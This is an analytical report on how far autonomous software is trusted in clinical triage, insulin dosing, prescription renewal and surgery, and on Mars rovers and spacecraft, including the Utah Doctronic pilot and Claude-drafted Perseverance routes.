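Patients with benign marks leave the urgent cancer pathway with their results and advice on when to seek help again. An NHS dermatologist reviews the pictures of those with suspected cancer or pre-cancer. Only 6 percent of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so this could save specialists a lot of time.

In 2025, DERM received European certification as a class III device, the highest-risk class. Skin Analytics claims in *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* that DERM is 99.8 percent accurate in ruling out cancer. If this means the share of discharged patients who are free of cancer, the figure is high partly because most patients referred urgently don't have cancer. Discharging all of them without an examination would be correct 94 percent of the time.

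Sensitivity is more informative. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed DERM at two NHS hospitals in 2021 and 2022. Among 8,571 skin lesions with a confirmed outcome, it detected 95 to 100 percent of melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted in a commentary that the company changed the algorithm partway through the study, so the results cover two versions. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 poster written entirely by the maker's employees, reports sensitivities of 94.6 to 98.1 percent for different kinds of lesion. At those rates, DERM would discharge one to three of the 60 people with cancer among 1,000 urgent referrals.

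Dermatologists also miss cancers, and NICE concluded that DERM may be about as accurate as they are, whether they see the patient in person or look at photographs. In May 2025 it allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE was less certain that the software would free up specialists' time. A DERM assessment costs £30, and a review by NHS staff adds only £8.20, so the argument for dropping the review rests more on the shortage of dermatologists than on the money saved.

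Skin Analytics' *Helping more people survive skin cancer* says that more than 40 NHS organisations use DERM, which has made over 250,000 assessments. The company has also introduced DERM Zero, a version that needs only an ordinary smartphone and could be used in pharmacies, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026). People who walk into a pharmacy are less likely to have cancer than those a doctor has referred urgently, so a positive result would be wrong more often, even if the software performed equally well.

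### Why these tasks suit a machine

| | IDx-DR | ChestLink | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there more than mild diabetic eye disease? | Is this chest X-ray normal? | Could this mark be cancer or pre-cancer? |
| Result that sends the patient away | No disease detected | Normal | Benign |
| Default in doubtful cases | See a specialist | A radiologist reads the X-ray | Choose the more serious type; a dermatologist reviews it |
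| Regulatory status | FDA authorisation in 2018; European class IIa | European class IIb; not lawful for autonomous use in Britain | European class III; conditional NHS use |
| Check that remains | Specialist examines referred patients | Radiologist reads everything not cleared | Dermatologist reviews suspicious cases; monitoring |

Each system sends doubtful cases to a person by default, and the wait rarely does much harm. A narrow question also makes the error rate measurable. Researchers can give the eye test to 198 people with the disease and count how many it finds. ChestLink's question is broader than it looks, because a normal X-ray shows no sign of dozens of conditions, some too rare to appear often in a trial. Oxipit compensates by leaving most X-rays to radiologists.

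The remaining human checks cover only the patients the software refers, so a clinic may never learn that someone the software cleared later fell ill and went elsewhere for care. These systems need regular checks on a sample of cleared patients more than they need another person to confirm the referrals.

### What the software was not asked to find

A specialist checking an eye for diabetic retinopathy may also notice signs of other diseases. In the 2018 trial, the expert readers found 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. The software also cleared 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. Its diabetic retinopathy results were correct in these cases, but a cleared patient could easily believe that the whole eye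 was healthy.

These numbers are small, but the loss matters more where the software replaces examinations that people already attend. A clinic could reduce the loss by telling patients which disease the test covers and by still giving them an occasional full examination.

Clinicians also know things about a patient that the image doesn't show. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. An automated report can describe the X-ray correctly and still wrongly reassure the patient. Nash and colleagues propose letting the doctor who ordered the X-ray ask a radiologist to read it.

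Performance in other populations is harder to judge because trials often include too few people from each group. The 2018 trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, and its researchers argue that detectors for individual lesions limit bias because the signs of retinopathy are the same in everyone. But only 12 of the 819 people in the main analysis were Asian. Black participants made up 28 percent of that group and 47 percent of the 73 people whose results the researchers could not analyse. The paper reports no significant racial difference between the two groups, although these counts suggest one. The software was not always responsible for the missing results, as 40 of the 73 people lacked a complete grading from the expert readers.

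NICE found that most of the evidence on DERM came from people with white skin, and it requires a health professional to review the results of patients with black or brown skin. This adds a human check where the error rate is least certain, but those patients may wait longer. The data NICE has asked the company to collect over the three years should show whether the review is still needed.

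## Prescribing, dosing and surgery without a clinician

An automated eye test can harm a patient by missing a disease, but there is usually time to find it later. Software that gives a drug or cuts tissue can injure the patient directly, and nobody can take back a dose once it is in the body. Developers have so far given such systems only limited control, and the most established ones adjust insulin doses.

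### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take sugar out of the blood, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, within hours. Too much can make someone lose consciousness.

An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Control-IQ, a widely used version from the American company Tandem, repeats this cycle every five minutes:

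1. The sensor estimates the glucose level and sends it to the pump.
2. An algorithm predicts the level 30 minutes ahead, taking account of insulin still active from earlier doses.
3. If the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre, the pump keeps to its preset background rate.
4. Above that range it gives more insulin, and below it less. If the prediction is under 70, it stops.
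5. If the prediction is over 180, it can add a correction dose, but only 60 percent of the calculated amount and at most once an hour.

The last step has limits because the pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. Insulin given in response to a false reading keeps working for hours, whereas if a dose is too small, the software can add more at the next opportunity.

The patient still has to enter the carbohydrates before eating so that the pump can give a dose for them, because insulin from a pump acts too slowly to catch up with a meal. The patient also replaces the sensor and tubing, responds to alarms and eats sugar if the glucose level falls too low. If the pump loses the sensor's signal for long, it returns to the preset background rate. The patient can supervise the system while awake, but it runs unsupervised during sleep unless an alarm wakes them.

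*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested Control-IQ on 168 people. The comparison group also had sensors and pumps but not this kind of automatic control. The automated group's time in the recommended glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the comparison group's stayed at 59 percent. After adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis.

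*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) extended the evidence to people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. The trial followed 319 adults for 13 weeks. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, fell from 8.2 to 7.3 percent with automated delivery and from 8.1 to 7.7 percent without it.

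Both trials compared the software with patients who managed their own doses, not with doctors. No clinician could adjust a patient's insulin every five minutes, so the software took over work that patients had been doing themselves. A dosing error also shows up quickly because the next glucose reading arrives in five minutes, whereas a mistake by software that renews prescriptions may take months to show.

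### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" that lets its AI office waive state laws for companies testing new products. In January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a telehealth company, would use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how the service works.

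The software may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The attached list has 192 entries, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico report, describes the list as 190 drugs, excluding pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injectables. This slightly overstates the exclusions, since the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and other painkillers, though no opioids.

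A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

The chatbot then asks about:

- the exact drug, the dose and how the patient takes it
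- the condition it treats, and whether it is working
- side effects
- other medicines and supplements that might interact with it
- recent illnesses, changes in long-term conditions and any laboratory tests that were due
- allergies
- symptoms linked to the drug or the condition.

If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal and sends it to the patient's pharmacy. It refers complex or contradictory cases to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI issued the renewal. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a renewal costs $4 and that Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the software.

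The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Position of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | In the loop |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Out of the loop, unless someone asks for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Out of the loop, unless someone asks for a doctor |

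According to press reports at the launch, doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug during the first phase. The list has nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 checks. But the signed agreement requires review only for the first 250 patients in total, an average of 1.3 patients for each drug on the list. Many drugs could therefore reach the second phase without a doctor having checked any renewals of them.

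### The 99.2 percent figure

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), company scientists wrote the paper and nobody had reviewed it independently.

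The study tested the diagnosis of new complaints in urgent care, such as a sore throat, which is a different task from renewing a prescription. A patient who wants more blood-pressure tablets already has a diagnosis, and the software has to find out whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug. A system could be excellent at diagnosis and still fail to ask about a recent fall in kidney function.

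The software and the clinician disagreed about the diagnosis in about 95 of the 500 consultations, but about treatment in only four. Some of this gap may arise because the same treatment, such as rest and fluids, suits several illnesses. The researchers may also have counted loosely similar plans as a match. Agreement measures only how often the software matches clinicians, who may be wrong.

Dangerous renewals are probably rare, and 500 cases are too few to find rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, a study of 500 would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none. At a million renewals a year, the same rate would produce 1,000 such mistakes.

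### The medical board's demand to stop

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter to the AI office recommending the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because the dose may need adjusting or the drug may now interact with another one. They also warned that patients who skip this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

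Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. The American College of Physicians later added that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness that the patient may not have thought worth an appointment.

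The state refused the next day. Officials at the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They offered to share data with the board and reminded it that its role was advisory.

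This was a fair reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it did not answer the board's main objection to software renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The state relied on a review that the later phases remove.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a fuller answer on 6 May. It considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's medical record before renewing any prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but not blood pressure, laboratory results, a new diagnosis or a note that a specialist wanted the drug stopped.

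The memorandum argues that ordinary care is often no better informed than the software. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency 30-day supply using only the pharmacy's own records. A careful family doctor who knows the patient would therefore be an unfair comparison, at least for the 22 percent of Utah adults who, on one estimate, have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed.

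But the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know them. Past records also help most with long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

The office decided not to make records compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and that the company record the reason if they decline both. One reason it gave was that the list of drugs the software may renew already left out those for which records matter most, including drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes metformin and statins, because the memorandum itself describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

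It proposed stricter rules for a few drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list, and patients taking any of three anti-clotting drugs would be asked about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each refill. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Those patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have their treatment reviewed twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. The state has since removed flecainide. The Associated Press reported that the state had removed several drugs in all, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) put the number at two.

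Relations with the board improved afterwards. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), members met on 18 June and discussed forming a working group with the AI office, though one complained that the state had started by asking how to do this rather than whether it should. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, later said a joint group was in place.

### The pilot's first results

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the software and the reviewing doctors had disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients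 were benefiting.

In May, Utah published figures for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 69 percent of the escalations were appropriate and 31 percent were too cautious.

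If an escalation that was too cautious counts as a request the doctor would have renewed, 100 typical requests would divide like this:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Software escalates | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The software and the doctors agreed on 85 of the 100 requests. A program that approved everything would have agreed with them on 75, so overall agreement is a poor measure of safety here. The 25 requests that the doctors would have held back are a more useful test. The software would have approved six of them, about a quarter.

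Those six were not necessarily dangerous. A second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned and usually sided with the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. By that more generous measure, about two of the 100 requests would have been wrongly approved. But the second doctor seems not to have reviewed the renewals the first had accepted, where a second opinion might have produced new objections, so this procedure could only raise the software's score.

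The reviewers worked for Doctronic. They knew what the software had recommended, so automation bias may have made them more inclined to agree with it. They also judged each case on the information the software had collected, so they could not easily notice a question that the chatbot should have asked. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The state has begun an independent review.

A better test would follow patients and compare hospital visits, laboratory results and missed doses between those who used the service and similar people who renewed their drugs in the usual way. Until that is done, the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. A patient's kidneys could slowly get worse on an unsuitable drug, and the family may never connect this with a renewal months earlier.

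Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1, so doctors were approving every renewal. Early headlines about prescriptions without a doctor described what the agreement permits later. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce needless escalations, but the software would also approve more doubtful renewals unless it got better at distinguishing them from sound ones.

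It is also unclear how much checking Phase 2 will involve. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 percent. The difference is 900 patients' renewals, when the software first acts alone. The agreement's 12-month term ran to 24 October 2026, and the state may extend it once, by up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots two weeks before that date.

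### First prescriptions and the federal regulator

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, this time with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term medicines in much the same way as Doctronic, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises. August AI's software also screens patients for suicidal thoughts (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*).

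The third, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals because its software chooses a patient's first treatment. The patient scans their face with an app and enters a medical history. The software grades the acne, picks one of eight creams, gels or similar products, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. No clinician has decided that the drug suits the patient, as one has before a renewal, so the state relies on the low risk of the drugs, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

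According to HealthDay, a doctor checks prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 in a weekly review, and at least 10 percent of later ones each month. Nolla met the licensing board before starting, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight. These arrangements appear to be a response to the state's earlier dispute with the board.

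States license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices, but software that prescribes could fall under either authority. Doctronic considers its product part of medical practice. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and in early July 2026 the FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

That month the FDA gave its first clearance to a device with a language model that communicates with patients. A clearance covers a particular device for a stated use, so it does not settle whether other companies' chatbots may prescribe. In August the agency published a discussion paper that scores how independently a software function acts. Scoring functions separately makes sense for a service like Doctronic's, where reading the label on a pill bottle carries much less risk than authorising the next 90 days of a blood thinner. A score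 would also have to reflect the review phase, since the same software acts far more independently in Phase 3 than in Phase 1.

### Surgery on pig organs

Autonomous surgery is much further from use on patients. Most surgical robots in use only copy the surgeon's hand movements. In *SRT-H* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported on a robot that carried out part of a gallbladder removal by itself.

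The robot learned from about 17 hours of demonstrations on pig gallbladders. One neural network processes the camera images and outputs the next step as a short instruction in words. A second network converts that instruction into instrument movements. If a grasp misses, the first network can detect the error and output a corrective instruction.

The researchers tested it on eight gallbladders that it had not seen before, all taken from dead pigs. It had to clip and then cut the duct and the artery that connect the organ to the body, a sequence of 17 steps. It completed every step on all eight organs without human intervention, though more slowly than an expert surgeon. It did not separate the gallbladder from the liver, which a surgeon would do next.

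An organ on a bench doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Eight successes are also very few, since even a robot that failed in 31 percent of operations would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Human surgeons seriously injure the main bile duct in well under 1 percent of gallbladder removals. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot's injury rate was below 0.5 percent, researchers would need about 600 operations in a row without such an injury.

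The robot would also need a safe fallback. A driverless car can often stop at the roadside, but a robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves a patient with an open wound, perhaps with an artery clipped but not yet cut. A surgeon would have to stay in practice and be ready to take over at once.

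## How rovers, spacecraft and undersea vehicles run themselves

Nobody can step in when a rover on Mars or a vehicle under an Antarctic ice shelf gets into difficulty, as a surgeon can with a robot in an operating theatre, and a radio message may arrive too late or not at all. Engineers have therefore had to leave some decisions to these machines.

### Why nobody can steer them live

Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the distance from Earth to Mars varies from about 55 million to 401 million kilometres. To correct a rover, engineers must receive a picture from Mars and then send a command back, so signals have to cross that distance twice. According to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that operates NASA's Perseverance, the rover averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself around obstacles.

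| Position of Mars | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance the rover drives in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 metres |
| Average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 39 metres |
| Farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes | 69 metres |

The last column leaves out the time an engineer needs to study the picture. Nine metres is far enough to reach a bad slope. A robotaxi at 30 mph would travel 3 miles during the shortest round trip and 22 miles during the longest.

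A rover that drives a few metres and then stops for advice may lose a day rather than 45 minutes, because the link to Mars isn't open all day. *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory in California that runs the rover, compares the rover's situation to crossing a desert with at most one phone call a day. Baker and Phillips cite both the delay and the gaps in contact as reasons for spacecraft autonomy, and add that nobody can go and repair the hardware.

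Radio signals fade quickly in seawater. Salt makes the water conduct electricity, so a radio wave drives currents in it, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. At a frequency of one megahertz, in the AM radio band, the wave loses nearly two-thirds of its strength every 25 centimetres. After 2.5 metres, about one part in 22,000 is left. Lower frequencies reach deeper but carry far too little data for live pictures.

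Engineers mostly use sound instead. It travels for kilometres under water, but at only about 1.5 kilometres a second, and echoes from the seabed and the ice can garble the message.

Seawater is the main barrier to radio contact with a vehicle under an ice shelf. Cold freshwater ice lets radio through quite well, and glaciologists use radar to measure glaciers more than a kilometre thick. But the ice does prevent the vehicle from surfacing to get a satellite fix or be picked up by a ship.

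### A spacecraft that worked from goals

Ground teams have traditionally controlled a distant spacecraft by sending a timed list of commands, such as to turn, start the engine or take a picture. The list works only if events go as the team expected. In May 1999, NASA tried another method on Deep Space 1, an experimental probe with an ion engine. A program called the Remote Agent received goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids for navigation and running the engine for a certain time, and worked out the commands on board.

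One of its three parts, the planner, used a model of what the spacecraft could do and which activities conflicted. For example, the probe could not point its camera at an asteroid while holding the direction it needed for thrust, so the planner had to schedule a turn between the two. It searched for an order of activities that met the goals without breaking these rules. It also gave many activities a range of start times, so that a small delay would not ruin the whole plan.

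The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into detailed commands, waited for one to finish before starting another that depended on it, and requested a new plan from the planner if the old one could no longer work.

The fault-diagnosis program, called Livingstone, had a model of the probe's components and how each could fail. It used the commands already sent to predict what the sensors should show. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely failure that would explain them, and then for a way to recover.

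Engineers tested this by feeding the software false evidence of faults. The Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, ignored a sensor that seemed to be giving false readings, and, when a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, switched to a way of controlling the probe that did not need that thruster. Because the engineers had chosen these faults, the test showed that the method worked in flight but not how it would handle a failure missing from its model.

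The software also had a fault of its own. On the second day, engineers noticed that the ion engine was still running when the plan required it to be off. Two processes in the executive were in a deadlock, each waiting for the other. One process was supposed to check whether anything had changed and, if not, sleep until it received a signal. If the signal came in the brief moment between the check and the sleep, the process missed it and never woke up.

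The probe was not in danger, because its ordinary flight software still worked and the ground team could stop the experiment. The team found the cause and judged that the same coincidence was unlikely to happen again soon. Without repairing the code, the team ran a shorter test on 21 May that met the remaining objectives.

Ground tests had missed the fault because it occurred only when two events happened in a particular order. Ordinary testing can easily miss such a rare coincidence, just as it can miss rare situations on the road. Two years before the fault appeared, however, NASA researchers had found the same kind of error elsewhere in the executive by using a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders of events in a simplified version of the software.

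### How Perseverance chooses its path

Perseverance's planners on Earth give the rover a destination and usually a series of waypoints, positions along the way where it takes up a new set of instructions. Its navigation software, called ENav, then finds its own way from one to the next:

1. A pair of cameras photographs the ground from slightly different positions, and a computer works out distances from the differences between the two pictures.
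2. The software turns these distances into a height map. It looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to WDRB.
3. It takes a set of candidate paths, calculates how well each one leads towards the goal and sorts them with the best first.
4. It checks the paths in that order for collisions, tipping and other dangers.
5. It picks the best path that has passed, and repeats the cycle as the rover moves.

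The safety check is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains that ACE estimates the lowest and highest position each wheel could take on the ground ahead, then tests the worst cases. For instance, the rover would tilt the most if its left wheels were as high as they could be and its right wheels as low. If it is safe even then, the software doesn't need to calculate exactly where each wheel will rest. This saves computation, but it also rules out some paths the rover could have driven safely.

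Even so, the check takes most of ENav's computing time. The software may have to test dozens of rover positions along hundreds of paths, as *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes, and the rover's main computers are based on hardware from 1997. ENav therefore doesn't look for the best path. According to *MLNav* (2022), it stops once it has found at least one safe path and has run a set number of checks. If the only safe path is at the bottom of the list, it has to check the whole list.

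Both papers propose using machine learning to sort the list better. In simulations for the 2020 paper, this greatly reduced the number of checks without lowering the success rate. Using a learned model here is fairly safe because ACE still has to approve the path, so a poor ranking would waste time but wouldn't make the rover take a path that had failed the check. ACE is a fixed geometric calculation, whereas Waymo describes the validation layer in its cars as AI-based.

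A dedicated computer processes the images while the rover moves. It also runs visual odometry, which compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has travelled. Counting wheel turns would give the wrong distance on loose ground, where wheels can turn without gripping. Visual odometry needs visible features to compare, and it has worked 99.83 percent of the time. In late 2024, one 75-metre stretch had so few features that it caused 42 percent of the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025. The team switched off the usual response to such failures for one drive and required a successful measurement only every 20 metres, since the rover could still free itself after slipping for that distance.

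ACE works from the shape of the ground, so it can miss dangers that have no distinctive shape, mainly sand. NASA explains that the rover does not detect sand without help, and that planners mark sandy areas on its map as "keep-out zones". The rover therefore relies partly on people who have studied the map beforehand, as driverless cars do on American streets.

The software still copes well with rocks that nobody could see in advance. In 2023, Perseverance drove 759 metres to cross a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, a distance of 520 metres in a straight line. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* attributes much of the difference to detours around rocks that did not show up in pictures from orbit.

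### How much of the driving is autonomous

Maimone and colleagues state that the Perseverance rover has done over 90 percent of its driving autonomously. The older Curiosity rover managed about 6 percent, according to *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026). But the 90 percent includes some driving in which Perseverance did not choose its path. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) explains what the figure covers and breaks down the distance driven up to September 2024.

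| What the rover does | Share of distance | Counted as autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Maps the ground and steers around hazards | 75% | Yes |
| Maps the ground and stops if there is a hazard ahead | 0.6% | Yes |
| Maps the ground, but follows the path from Earth regardless | 15% | Yes |
| Follows the path from Earth without mapping | 9% | No |

In the third row, the software builds a map without using it to judge whether the path is safe. The map may have other uses, but people made the driving decisions. Three-quarters is therefore a better estimate of how much of its route Perseverance has chosen for itself, and the share was still 75 percent in December 2025. On 19 June 2025, the rover drove a record 411.7 metres in a day and steered itself for 403 of them.

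The share also depends on how much risk people let the software take. In March 2024, Perseverance reached ground where ENav could find no acceptable path. For two months, planners on Earth drove it only as far as they could see a safe path, and it averaged 43 metres per drive, compared with its usual 130 metres with ENav.

The ground was rocky and steep, but some of the difficulty came from the settings. Engineers had set the software to keep the rover off slopes above 16 degrees, based on a test rover's poor performance in pure sand. After running thousands of simulations, they raised the limit to 24 degrees, according to Verma (2026) in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*. They also let the rover drive over rocks with less clearance. This supports Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is partly a design decision, since the same rover with the same cameras gained more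 freedom when its engineers accepted more risk.

### Finding its own position

By 2026, Perseverance was driving well enough that uncertainty about its position had become the main limit on its range. Small errors in visual odometry add up, and JPL reports that after a long drive the rover's position estimate could be off by up to 35 metres. With an error that large, the rover has to stay 35 metres further from every patch of sand marked as a keep-out zone on its map. In a narrow corridor, it soon has nowhere safe to go and stops.

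People on Earth then compared a panorama from the rover with pictures from orbit, found the matching place and sent the position back, which could take a day or more. Since 2 February 2026, the rover has been able to make this comparison on board. It now takes about two minutes to find its position to within about 25 centimetres. When engineers tried the method on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the right place every time.

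The program runs on a smartphone processor from the unit that Perseverance used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is much faster than the rover's main computers but has no radiation protection, and some of its memory is faulty. The rover therefore runs the calculation more than once and accepts the position only if two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February, the first attempt failed because of a memory error, and the next two gave identical results. Repeating the calculation protects well against random memory errors, but a mistake in the program or the map would give the same wrong answer each time.

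JPL claims that the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, but it needs daylight, power, and a map that people have prepared and sent. The map for the first test covered only about a square kilometre. Even so, the new method removes a delay that used to end many drives early. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance's total driving distance reached 45.22 kilometres, the longest of any vehicle on another world.

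### The routes that an AI model planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes drafted by Claude, a general-purpose AI model from the American company Anthropic. JPL's account, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and many later headlines described the drives as "AI-planned". The term is accurate, but Claude worked on Earth and did not drive the rover.

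Claude chose the waypoints, which human planners normally do. It examined images from a Mars orbiter and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous path with waypoints along it. It did this before the drive, so the work was unrelated to the signal delay.

Engineers then tested the commands on a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. JPL's introduction describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", but according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there, so people had a part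 in choosing the route. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, but its account of these changes is probably reliable because it makes its product look slightly less capable.

On Mars, the rover steered itself in the usual way. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover building its height map and evaluating possible paths between the waypoints. It drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. The second drive took two and a half hours, an average of about 98 metres an hour, which is close to the rover's normal speed. A NASA map shows that it stayed very close to the planned route.

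Two successful drives are weak evidence of how good the waypoints were. The engineers had removed at least one weakness, and ENav would have avoided most rocks even if a waypoint had been badly placed. Nobody has published a comparison with routes human planners drew for the same ground. The drives also made up about 1 percent of the distance Perseverance had covered by then.

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate they will halve the time they spend planning routes. That would be the main benefit, though the checking still takes time. Ten months later, Verma, the chief engineer for the mission's robotic operations, wrote that the team was "exploring" the use of generative AI to propose routes, which suggests that this was not yet routine.

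### Choosing what to observe

After a rover drives to a new place, scientists usually have to wait for its pictures before they can pick a rock to study, and the rover may lose most of a day's scientific work in the meantime. A program called AEGIS can make a first choice without waiting for them. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* describes how AEGIS uses wide-angle pictures to select targets for SuperCam, an instrument that analyses rocks from a distance with a laser.

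Scientists tell AEGIS what kind of target they want, for example by brightness, size or shape. The program finds the rocks in the picture, ranks them against this description, and points the instrument at the best one without anyone on Earth approving the choice. When an earlier version ran on Curiosity, it hit the kind of rock the scientists wanted 93 percent of the time. Its engineers estimated that pointing the instrument without looking would have succeeded about 24 percent of the time. A wrong choice wastes a little time and energy, so the decision is easy to leave to a machine.

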